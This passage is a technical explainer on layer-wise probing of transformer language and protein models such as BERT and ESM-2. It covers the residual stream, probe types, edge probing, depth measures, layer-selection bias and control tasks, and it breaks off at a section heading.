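# Layer-wise probing of transformers: where language and protein models encode structure, meaning and function

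## What a transformer layer is and what probing asks of it

Layer-wise probing is a method for studying what information a trained neural network's internal vectors (lists of numbers) contain, and at what depth. A researcher runs sentences or protein sequences through the network without altering it and records the vectors that each layer produces. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, on one layer's vectors at a time to predict a property such as a word's part of speech. Comparing the scores across layers shows where in the network the property is easiest to predict. Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Protein language models are also transformers, but their input is a chain of amino acids instead of a sentence.

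Probing studies often use BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, or ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, made up of common words and fragments used to build rarer ones. In ESM-2, each token is a residue, or one amino acid in the chain, and 20 amino acids account for almost all of the input. For each token, the network looks up a stored vector, the embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position, since attention by itself does not depend on word order. These embeddings are layer 0, and they contain no information about the neighbouring words. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, gives the example of "bear", whose unrelated noun and verb senses share a single vector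 if each word's vector is fixed.

The layers above supply the context. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built each layer from two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of each token in the sequence and divides by √d, where d is the length of a key, because large products would make training difficult. A softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for the token is the average of the values under those weights:

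outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original model). Each head has its own matrices, so a single layer can link a verb to its subject and a pronoun to a noun at the same time. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, so content from other tokens can enter a vector only through attention. In the original model, this network expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and projects the result back to 512.

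Both parts add their output to the vector they receive. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, h is a token's vector, called its hidden state, l is the number of the layer, and a and f are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

The hidden state at layer l is the embedding plus everything that the layers up to l have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that Vaswani and colleagues put after each addition. BERT kept this design, so for BERT the sum is an approximation.

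Each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state, which keeps the same length throughout, so the same kind of probe fits every layer. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of earlier content. If a probe's score falls in the later layers, those layers have probably overwritten the property or recast it in a form that is harder to read.

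### Model sizes and the two training objectives

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports results mainly for two model sizes. ESM-2 comes in more sizes, and *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) includes five of them in its comparison.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 |
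| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 |
| ESM-2 8M | 6 | 320 |
| ESM-2 35M | 12 | 480 |
| ESM-2 150M | 30 | 640 |
| ESM-2 650M | 33 | 1,280 |
| ESM-2 3B | 36 | 2,560 |

Layer 12 is the last layer of BERT-base, the middle of BERT-large and a third of the way up ESM-2 3B. Comparing layers across models is therefore fairer by relative depth (the layer's position as a percentage of the total) than by layer number.

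BERT and ESM-2 are masked models. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random and had the network predict the originals from the context on both sides. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They also trained BERT to predict whether two passages were consecutive in the source text. ESM-2 was trained on the same fill-in task with a trillion amino acids. Autoregressive models, such as GPT and the ProGen2 family of protein models, learn to predict each token from those before it, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

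In an autoregressive model, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, which limits what a probe can find. In "Mary pushed John", the hidden state of "Mary" contains no information about "pushed" at any layer, so a probe given just that vector can only guess whether Mary did the pushing. In a masked model, the same token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence.

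Both training objectives are self-supervised, so the correct answers come from the raw sequence and nobody labels nouns or helices. There is still reason to expect structure in the hidden states, because structure helps with prediction. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, discuss the standard example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". To predict "are" rather than "is", a model has to link the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun "cabinet". Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, offer a similar explanation for proteins. Residues that touch in the folded molecule tend to interact chemically, which creates statistical dependencies between them, so one residue helps predict the other when it is masked.

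### Properties of language

Most probing studies of text use the same set of labels from earlier language processing work. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, defined most of these labels as tasks for a common type of probe and explained one with the sentence "Mary pushed John". The longer sentence "Mary pushed John, and he fell" can illustrate seven properties.

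| Property | What the label records | In the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The word class of a token | "pushed" is a verb |
| Inflection | The grammatical form of a word | "fell" is the past tense of "fall" |
| Constituent | The type of phrase that a span of words forms | "pushed John" is a verb phrase |
| Dependency | The grammatical relation of a word to the word it depends on | "Mary" is the subject of "pushed" |
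| Named entity | The kind of thing that a name refers to | "John" is a person |
| Semantic role | The part that someone or something plays in an event | Mary is the pusher, John the one pushed |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "he" and "John" do |

Dependencies and semantic roles look alike here, but they differ in "John was pushed by Mary", where John is the grammatical subject and Mary is still the pusher. Dependencies belong to syntax, which concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences, and semantic roles belong to semantics, which concerns meaning. Inflection belongs to morphology, the internal structure of words.

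These distinctions are less clear in practice. Languages differ greatly in how much they use inflection to mark syntax. In Kulmizev and Nivre's Finnish example, case endings identify the subject and object of "the dog chased the cat", whereas English uses word order. A probe for syntax may therefore succeed by detecting case endings. Constituents and dependencies come from two rival traditions of describing sentence structure, and converting one description into the other is usually heuristic and loses information. The best layer for one may not be the best for the other.

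The properties also differ in how much context they require, which is one reason to expect them to peak at different depths. The word "John" on its own suggests a noun and a person, but a probe needs information from elsewhere in the sentence to determine whom "he" refers to.

### Properties of proteins

The protein example here is HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to replicate and a target of HIV drugs. The simplest property is amino acid type, the protein counterpart of a word's identity. For example, residue 27 of the protease is glycine. Secondary structure is the local shape of the chain, most often a helix or a strand. Strands lie side by side to form sheets. Most of the protease consists of strands, with a short helix near the end. Studies sort residues into three classes (helix, strand and other) or into eight finer ones.

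Two residues are in contact if they lie within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein (an angstrom is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) but at least six positions apart in the sequence. In the protease, the chain doubles back on itself in several places, which brings residues that are far apart in the sequence close together. The contact map lists all pairs in contact. Only 1.3% of residue pairs in the data that Vig and colleagues used were in contact, so a probe that always predicted "no contact" would almost always be right. A binding site is a region where the protein attaches to another molecule. Vig and colleagues use the protease as an example, in which glycine 27 is part of the site where inhibitor drugs bind. About 4.8% of positions in their data were in binding sites.

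Each of the remaining properties gives the whole protein one label. Fold is the overall arrangement of helices and strands. The SCOPe database, which classifies proteins by structure, puts HIV-1 protease among the acid proteases. Stability is a number for how well the folded shape holds up, such as the protein's melting temperature or its resistance to digestion by enzymes. Subcellular location is the compartment of the cell where the protein resides. The dataset Joeres and colleagues used for it has ten classes, such as nucleus, cytoplasm and mitochondrion, and covers only proteins from eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. HIV-1 protease acts mainly inside newly formed virus particles, so it fits none of these classes well.

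A probe for a whole-protein property takes one vector per protein, but the model produces one per residue. Researchers usually average the residue vectors, a step called pooling, although the model was not trained to produce such averages.

### The question and the basic inference

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put the question behind a probe as a sentence with a gap: "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" To answer it for part of speech at layer 5, a researcher collects the hidden states of layer 5 for many words whose part of speech annotators have marked. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher fits a classifier, in the simplest case

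prediction = softmax(W h + b),

where h is the hidden state and the matrix W and the vector b are the only numbers that the fitting changes. The classifier then labels words that played no part in the fitting. If it does so accurately, the inference is that the layer carries readable information about part of speech, or, in the usual term, that the property is decodable from it.

A layer computes its output only from the output of the layer below, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot add information about the input. Probes on deeper layers still often do better than probes on shallow ones, because deeper layers often put the information in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same image printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only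 the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time to run away.

In a transformer, the theorem holds for the vectors of all tokens taken together. A single token's vector can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other positions. At layer 0, the vector for "he" contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so anything about John that a probe finds in it at layer 8 came through attention.

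A high score may be due in large part to the probe itself, and a property that the probe can read may have no effect on the model's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore classifies probing as correlational.

### From image networks to BERTology

Alain and Bengio developed linear probes for image recognition and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. In one test, they attached probes along the depth of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories, and had each probe predict the same categories. The probes' error rate was 99% on the raw input and 94% after the first of 16 blocks, then fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the network's random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% even before training, so a good score does not by itself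 prove that the network has learned anything.

Language-processing researchers soon asked similar questions about recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The studies that *CxGBERT* (2020) lists as precursors tested whether sentence vectors encoded properties such as sentence length. In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues used linear classifiers to test whether translation systems had learned morphology and parts of speech.

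Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, then systematically compared the layers of recurrent, transformer and convolutional language models that they had trained on the same billion-word corpus. A linear probe for part of speech did best at the lowest layer of the recurrent model, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network, with accuracies of 97.2% to 97.4%. Linear probes for constituents did best at the same layer or higher, reaching an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of nearly 80%, against 18.1% for fixed word vectors. The researchers tested coreference by checking whether a pronoun's vector resembled that of the noun it stood for, without training a probe. This method worked best near the top layer, where it succeeded in 52% to 57% of cases.

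Peters and colleagues concluded that the embeddings capture morphology, the lower layers local syntax, and the higher layers longer-range relations such as coreference. The evidence about the embeddings is mixed. They concluded that the embeddings encode little meaning because of poor results on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway". Accuracy on these was 11.5% with the recurrent model's embeddings, but 48.8% with the transformer's.

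BERT appeared later the same year, and its success on benchmarks prompted so much research on its internals that the field became known as BERTology. The field's best-known claim is that BERT's layers follow the order of a classical language-processing pipeline. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied the approach to protein models.

### Why the last layer need not be the most useful

In ResNet-50, probe accuracy improves steadily with depth because the network is trained to classify the same ImageNet categories that the probes test. Its final step is a linear classifier, so training pushes the last layer to make those categories easy to separate.

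The last layer of a self-supervised model such as BERT or ESM-2 must make the identity of a missing token easy to read, whether or not it preserves information about syntax or fold. The information most useful for another task may therefore be clearest in earlier layers, before the top layers reshape it for token prediction. Joeres and colleagues cite work on text models that divides masked prediction into two phases. Information about the input token's identity decreases in the middle layers as context is added, then increases again near the top.

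Early results fit this account. When Devlin and colleagues fed frozen BERT-base vectors to a small recurrent network that labelled named entities, the last layer gave an F1 score of 94.9, the second-to-last 95.6, and the last four joined together 96.1. Tenney and colleagues' probe scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when it used a weighted mix of all layers instead of the top layer joined to the embeddings. Peters and colleagues found the most transferable vectors in the middle of their networks. These differences are modest, and the top layer was still useful.

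Joeres and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the training objective while keeping the architecture the same. They trained ESM-2 150M further on each of six protein tasks and probed every layer again. In the original model, scores on these tasks did not rise steadily with depth. After the extra training they generally did, much as in ResNet-50, but the model became worse at filling in masked residues. The original ESM-2 and ProGen2 models improved almost continuously with depth at their own training task. The position of the peak therefore depends on how closely the probed property resembles what the model learned to predict. Secondary structure, which is labelled residue by residue, resembles that task more than a whole-protein label does, and its scores kept rising through most of the network.

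## How a probe turns a layer's hidden states into a score

Each point on a layer-wise curve depends on the vector that represents a word, the method of combining a whole protein's vectors, the type of classifier and the examples used to score it. These choices can change the curve's height and sometimes the position of its peak.

### Saving the hidden states

The researcher first freezes the model, because training the probe could otherwise change the model's internal vectors to suit the task (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*). A high score would then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

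The next step is to run labelled data through the model, usually as whole sentences even if the label concerns one word. Li and Subramani (*Model Internal Sleuthing*, 2025) probed 25 text models for the base form and inflection of words. They ran complete sentences from annotated corpora through each model and recorded the target word's vector at every layer.

A single run produces the vectors for every layer, but storing them takes a lot of space. Counting layer 0, ESM-2 650M produces 34 vectors of 1,280 numbers for each residue, or 43,520 in total. Joeres and colleagues needed about 20 terabytes for their 13 protein models, and they skipped the residue-level tests for two of the largest because the files would have been too big.

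Most researchers save the residual stream at the end of each layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) also probed the modules inside each layer.

### Matching vectors to labels

Annotators label words, but a model's tokens may be fragments of words. In an example from Tenney and colleagues, the model splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples". Their software aligns the annotated text with the tokens character by character and transfers each label to the matching tokens. Protein models mostly avoid this problem because one residue is usually one token. But ProtGPT2 merges several residues into a token, so Joeres and colleagues could not test it on residue-level labels.

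A word split into two tokens has two vectors at each layer. Li and Subramani used the last token's vector, citing evidence that it encodes the meaning of the whole word. In an autoregressive model, the last token is also the first position at which the model has processed the entire word. The main alternative is to average the word's vectors.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) compared probes that use the last token's vector with probes that use the average of the token vectors, across 16 autoregressive models. In predicting a word's last letter, the last-token probes beat a baseline by 31 percentage points and the average-vector probes beat it by 18. The baseline used only simple facts such as the word's length and its unordered set of letters. For the first letter, the average worked better.

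For a label that covers a whole sequence, the pooled vector at layer l is usually the mean of the n token vectors:

h̄ₗ = (1/n) Σⱼ hₗ,ⱼ

Odonnat and colleagues excluded padding and special tokens, such as the markers for the beginning and end of a text, from the average. Padding is filler that brings short inputs up to the length of the longest one in a batch. If the average included padding, a protein's vector would depend on which other proteins were in its batch.

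Averaging discards the order of the vectors and can dilute local information. One of Joeres and colleagues' datasets consists of mutated versions of a fluorescent protein about 237 residues long, so each residue's vector makes up about 0.4% of the average. A mutation can still affect the average by more than this share, because attention allows it to change other residues' vectors too.

Studies of autoregressive text models often use the last token's vector instead, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does. Only this vector can reflect the entire input. A low score for a whole-sequence property can therefore mean that the pooling method lost information that the layer contained.

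### Splitting the data and standardising the vectors

The researcher splits the labelled examples into a training set to fit the probe, a validation set to help choose settings, and a test set to compute the final score. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used 100,000 training examples for each task and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

A random split can make the test too easy, because a probe can memorise the label of a word that appears in both the training and test data. Acharya and colleagues therefore kept all examples of each word on the same side of the split.

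*Match and Correct* (2026) used probes to predict distances between residues from the layers of Evoformer, a part of the structure predictor AlphaFold 2, with two data splits that test different things. It trained one probe on some proteins and tested it on others. It also fitted a separate probe to each protein and tested it on residue pairs left out of the fitting. Success on the second test does not show that a probe would work on a new protein.

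Many studies then standardise the vectors. For each position in the vector, they subtract the mean μ and divide by the standard deviation σ, both computed from the training data alone:

z = (h − μ) / σ

Standardisation matters because the numbers in a hidden state can differ enormously in size. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. Most probes penalise large weights, but a position with very large values needs only a tiny weight to influence the prediction, so without standardisation the penalty would have little effect on it.

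### Logistic and ridge-regression probes

For labels that are classes, such as parts of speech, the usual choice is logistic regression, which applies a softmax to one score per class:

P(class c | z) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · z + bₖ)

If the scores for a word are 2 for noun and 0 for verb, and there are no other classes, the probe gives noun a probability of 88%. Fitting means finding the weights w and offsets b that minimise

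−(1/m) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | zᵢ) + λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖²

where m is the number of training examples and yᵢ is the correct class of example i. The first term is large if the probe gives the correct classes low probabilities. The second is the penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Tenney and colleagues' data has 48 part-of-speech tags, so a logistic probe for them on one layer of BERT-base has 36,912 numbers to fit.

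Ridge regression suits numerical labels such as melting temperature. The vectors form the rows of a matrix Z and the labels the rows of a matrix Y. The probe minimises ‖ZW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², which has an exact solution:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix. If there are fewer examples than numbers in a vector, many choices of W fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty picks one with small weights. Ridge regression can also predict classes if each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The predicted class is the one with the highest output. Li and Subramani used this version with λ = 0.01. The formula requires no iterative training, which saves time when there are dozens of layers to probe.

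Researchers can also choose λ from the data. *Structure-Aware Masking for Protein Representation Learning* (2026) fits ridge probes to averaged ESM-2 vectors and tries nine values of λ from 0.000001 to 100. It compares them by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after fitting it on the other four.

The score depends on the type of label. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. For classes, Joeres and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, even if one class is rare. For numerical labels, they used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted and measured values. A score of 0.8 on one of these scales is not equivalent to 0.8 on another, so tasks should be compared by the layers at which their scores rise and fall, not by how high the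 scores are.

### Multilayer and nearest-neighbour probes

A linear probe misses properties that depend on a combination of features. Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two features is present. No weighted sum of the two separates these cases from the rest, but a multilayer probe can do it. Li and Subramani's version has one hidden layer of 64 units:

prediction = softmax(ReLU(Z W₁) W₂)

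The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. At most depths, the probe with a ReLU was slightly more accurate than the linear one at identifying a word's base form. A more flexible probe is also better at memorising its training data, a problem that control tasks address.

Nearest-neighbour probes have no weights to fit. To predict a protein's stability from one layer, a researcher finds the training proteins whose vectors at that layer are closest to the protein's vector and averages their measured stabilities. To predict a class, the researcher picks the most common class among the neighbours. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) uses this method to follow how successive layers group proteins with similar properties. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), a study of word meaning, classifies such comparisons of unaltered vectors separately from trained probes.

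A linear probe can pick out a single direction in a 1,280-dimensional space and ignore the rest. The ordinary distance between two vectors counts every dimension, so a nearest-neighbour probe works well only if the property strongly affects which vectors are close together. In practice, the two probes often roughly agree on which layer is best. Joeres and colleagues fitted both types to every layer, using ten neighbours for each nearest-neighbour prediction, and the best layers for the two types were a median of two layers apart.

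### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues developed edge probing to test properties of words, phrases and pairs of expressions with a single type of probe. Each example has a label and either one span of text, for parts of speech, constituents and named entities, or two, for dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. For a semantic role in "Mary pushed John", the spans are "pushed" and "Mary", and the label marks Mary as the one pushing.

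The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. It first reduces each vector to 256 numbers, with separate learned matrices for the first and second span. It then combines the reduced vectors e of a span into one vector r:

r = Σᵢ aᵢ eᵢ, with aᵢ = softmaxᵢ(w · eᵢ)

Unlike a plain average, the learned vector w lets some words count more than others. Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors and feeds them to a small multilayer network. The network outputs a separate probability for each label, so several labels can apply at once. One of the tasks needs this because its labels describe attributes such as whether a participant was aware of the event and whether the participant still existed afterwards.

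The probe has no access to the other words, so its score on layer 0 shows how much the words in the spans reveal by themselves. For semantic roles, BERT-base's embeddings alone gave an F1 score of 75.4, compared with 91.3 for a mix of all layers.

Edge probing tests only whether a probe can label spans, because the researcher supplies the spans. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those of a parser, which has to find the phrases too. Edge probing also does not test whether the vectors encode a whole syntax tree; the structural probe is meant to test that. The training data had 2.1 million labels for part of speech but only about 1,800 for a set of difficult pronouns, where BERT-large's score had a margin of error of about 6 points.

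### Three measures of depth

The simplest way to locate a property is to train a separate probe on each layer and plot the scores. The score peaks at the layer where that type of probe predicts the property best. Tenney, Das and Pavlick criticized this approach because information about a span may be spread over several layers, and later layers may discard what earlier ones contained. For edge probing, they therefore used two measures that combine layers.

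The first uses a technique from ELMo, a recurrent language model that *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced. The probe receives a weighted sum of a token's vectors from all layers, from 0 to L:

hᵢ = γ Σₗ sₗ hᵢ,ₗ, with s = softmax(a)

Here hᵢ,ₗ is the vector of token i at layer l. The probe learns the numbers a and the overall scale γ together with its other weights, separately for each task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under the mixing weights s:

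centre of gravity = Σₗ l · sₗ

A high centre of gravity suggests that the probe relies mostly on later layers. But in a 24-layer model, the centre of gravity is 12 both when all layers have equal weight and when layer 12 has all the weight. To tell these cases apart, Tenney, Das and Pavlick also reported how far the weights were from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₗ sₗ log((L + 1) sₗ). This is zero if all weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on fewer layers.

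The weights also need careful interpretation because they multiply vectors of different magnitudes. A layer with large vectors can contribute a lot to the sum despite a small weight.

The second measure is cumulative scoring. The researcher trains a series of probes P₀, P₁ and so on up to P_L, where Pₗ has access to layer l and all layers below it. The gain from a layer is the improvement in the score when the probe gets access to it:

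Δₗ = Score(Pₗ) − Score(Pₗ₋₁)

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains, starting from layer 1:

expected layer = Σₗ l · Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

The table shows an invented model with four layers above the embeddings.

| Layer | Cumulative score | Gain | Single-layer score | Mixing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – | 70 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 78 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 86 | 6 | 83 | 0.20 |
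| 3 | 88 | 2 | 87 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 88 | 0 | 84 | 0.25 |

The gains add up to 18, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 18 = 28/18, or about 1.6. The measure covers only what context adds, so it excludes the 70 points from layer 0 and the 12 points that the full probe misses. The single-layer curve for the same model peaks at layer 3, and the centre of gravity is 2.7.

These results are consistent. The expected layer is low because most examples that need context become solvable after one or two layers. The single-layer peak is at layer 3 because that layer alone provides nearly everything the probe needs, including for the harder examples. Layer 4 scores lower on its own, but the cumulative score doesn't drop because the probe can still use layer 3. The centre of gravity describes how a probe with access to all layers distributes its weight among them.

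The single-layer curve is the relevant measure for extracting a property from one layer. The expected layer better indicates how much processing a typical example requires. In BERT-large, too, the gains tended to come much earlier than the largest mixing weights. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute these early gains to shortcuts that let a probe guess many easy cases from shallow statistics.

The expected layer is not a true average over examples, partly because gains can be negative. An extra layer may add distracting features that cause the probe to overfit. Tenney, Das and Pavlick observed this mainly in the last one or two layers. If the final cumulative score in the table were 86 instead of 88, the last gain would be −2 and the expected layer would fall from 1.6 to 1.25, with no change in layers 1 to 3. The measure is also unstable when the total gain is small, because it divides by that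 total.

### Picking the best of many noisy layers

Every score contains some chance error, so the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. Suppose all 25 layers of BERT-large, counting layer 0, had a true accuracy of 90% on some task. With 1,000 test words, each measured score would typically be off by about one point. If the errors were independent, the best of the 25 scores would average nearly 92%. The actual inflation is usually smaller, because the layers are tested on the same words and neighbouring layers have similar vectors.

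This also biases comparisons with the last layer, because the best layer can never score below the last one on the same data. If 25 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the last would score highest only 4% of the time. Finding that some earlier layer beats the last is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless the gap is larger than chance would produce.

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters for models of EEG recordings, which track the brain's electrical activity. They chose the layer l* with the best validation score and calculated

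penalty = maxₗ test(l) − test(l*)

where test(l) is the test score of layer l. The penalty is the amount by which choosing the layer on the test data would have raised the reported score. Over 36 comparisons it averaged 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.191. In nine of the 36, the choice of method reversed the result of comparing the best layer with the output layer. Some of the study's test sets contain recordings from only two or four people, so the scores are unusually noisy.

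The effect was smaller in Acharya and colleagues' language models. They split their data into three parts and chose the layer for each part using the other two. The highest score over all layers exceeded the score of the layer chosen this way by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly selects one of 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data.

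Some studies choose the best layer and report its score on the same data. Joeres and colleagues did this with their validation data, so their best-layer scores are probably slightly too high. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best layers by test accuracy, but they called the resulting improvements "oracle" gains and described them as upper bounds. As an alternative, they proposed always probing language models at 60% of their depth. This avoids a search on each new dataset, but they chose 60% by looking at where the same models had scored highest.

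### Flat curves

Separate test data corrects the score, but it does not make the position of the peak meaningful. Li and Subramani's linear probe for inflection in BERT-base had these accuracies:

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |

The score peaks at 50% depth, but it is only 0.6 points higher there than at 25%. With 1,000 test words, each of these scores would have a typical error of about half a point, so another sample could easily put the peak at 25%. The table is evidence that inflection is easy to read throughout the model and somewhat easier in the middle than at either end, but not that BERT-base encodes inflection at layer 6.

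Curves also flatten if a task is too easy, so a flat curve near the maximum may hide differences between layers that a harder task would reveal. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias on every layer of BERT-base and GPT-2 Small. In one setting, the scores were almost perfect at every depth. In a harder setting with the same models, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points.

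To break near-ties, Joeres and colleagues' software selects the shallowest layer whose score is within 2% of the best. Applied to the five accuracies above, this rule would select the 25% layer instead of the 50% layer. The rule is a sensible way to save computing time, but it systematically favours early layers, so it gives a biased estimate of where a property is clearest. The software also repeats the selection with five random samples of the data and warns the user if the selected layers differ widely.

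A claim about location is more informative if it gives the whole range of layers whose scores are too close to distinguish. The spacing of the probed layers also limits precision. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each model, so they could locate a change only to within about 8% of the model's depth.

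## How much of the score comes from the probe itself

Fitting a probe usually takes thousands of labelled examples, and a flexible probe can learn much of the task from them. Most English words almost always have the same part of speech, and a word's identity is usually easy to read from its hidden state. A probe can therefore score well by memorising each word's label during fitting, for example that "walk" is a verb (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), without detecting the word's role in the sentence. Acharya and colleagues prevented this by keeping words in the training set out of the test set, but in the standard part-of-speech corpora most words occur in both.

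### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorise by training it on control tasks. A control task gives each word type (distinct word) a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. For part of speech, they drew the labels from the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English, in proportion to how common the tags are. The word "pushed", for example, might be labelled a plural noun in every sentence. Grammar and context don't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and recall its label.

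Their second task was to find the word on which each word depends. In the control version, a word type always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and chance decides which. In both cases,

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Low selectivity means the probe has enough capacity to reach a similar score by memorising. It does not prove that the probe memorised on the real task.

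The table shows results for the first of ELMo's two recurrent layers. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words with a single matrix, so it is the counterpart of a linear probe for tasks on word pairs.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
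| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For part of speech, the large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Nearly all its extra capacity helped only with memorising, and a hidden layer of 10 units did almost as well on the real task. Smaller training sets and penalties on large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during fitting, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it mostly failed to raise selectivity for multilayer probes.

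The linear and multilayer probes also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe was better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the corpus labels it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two separate features, having a plural ending and being a name, into a distinction that ELMo itself may not encode.

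### Two layers, two rankings

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4), because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2% to 65.2% between the two layers. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the embeddings, which makes words easier for a probe to identify and lets it make more use of what it has memorised.

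This weakens the claim that the first layer encodes part of speech better, because its six-point advantage in recalling arbitrary labels could easily produce a 0.6-point lead on the real task. It does not establish that the second layer is better. The evidence for dependencies is mixed. The multilayer probe was more selective on the second layer (1.4 against −1.0), but the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first (6.7 against 6.2).

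A probe's accuracy on a control task reflects both its capacity and how easily it can identify words from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random, but in their own results the same linear probe had different control accuracies on different layers. The influence of the vectors also complicated the results of *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where the probe is a learned prompt. This method scored 74% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

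High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests, because a control task tests for only one shortcut. The likely shortcut can be something other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore used two controls. One gave all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. In the main results, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

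### Layer 0, static vectors and untrained networks

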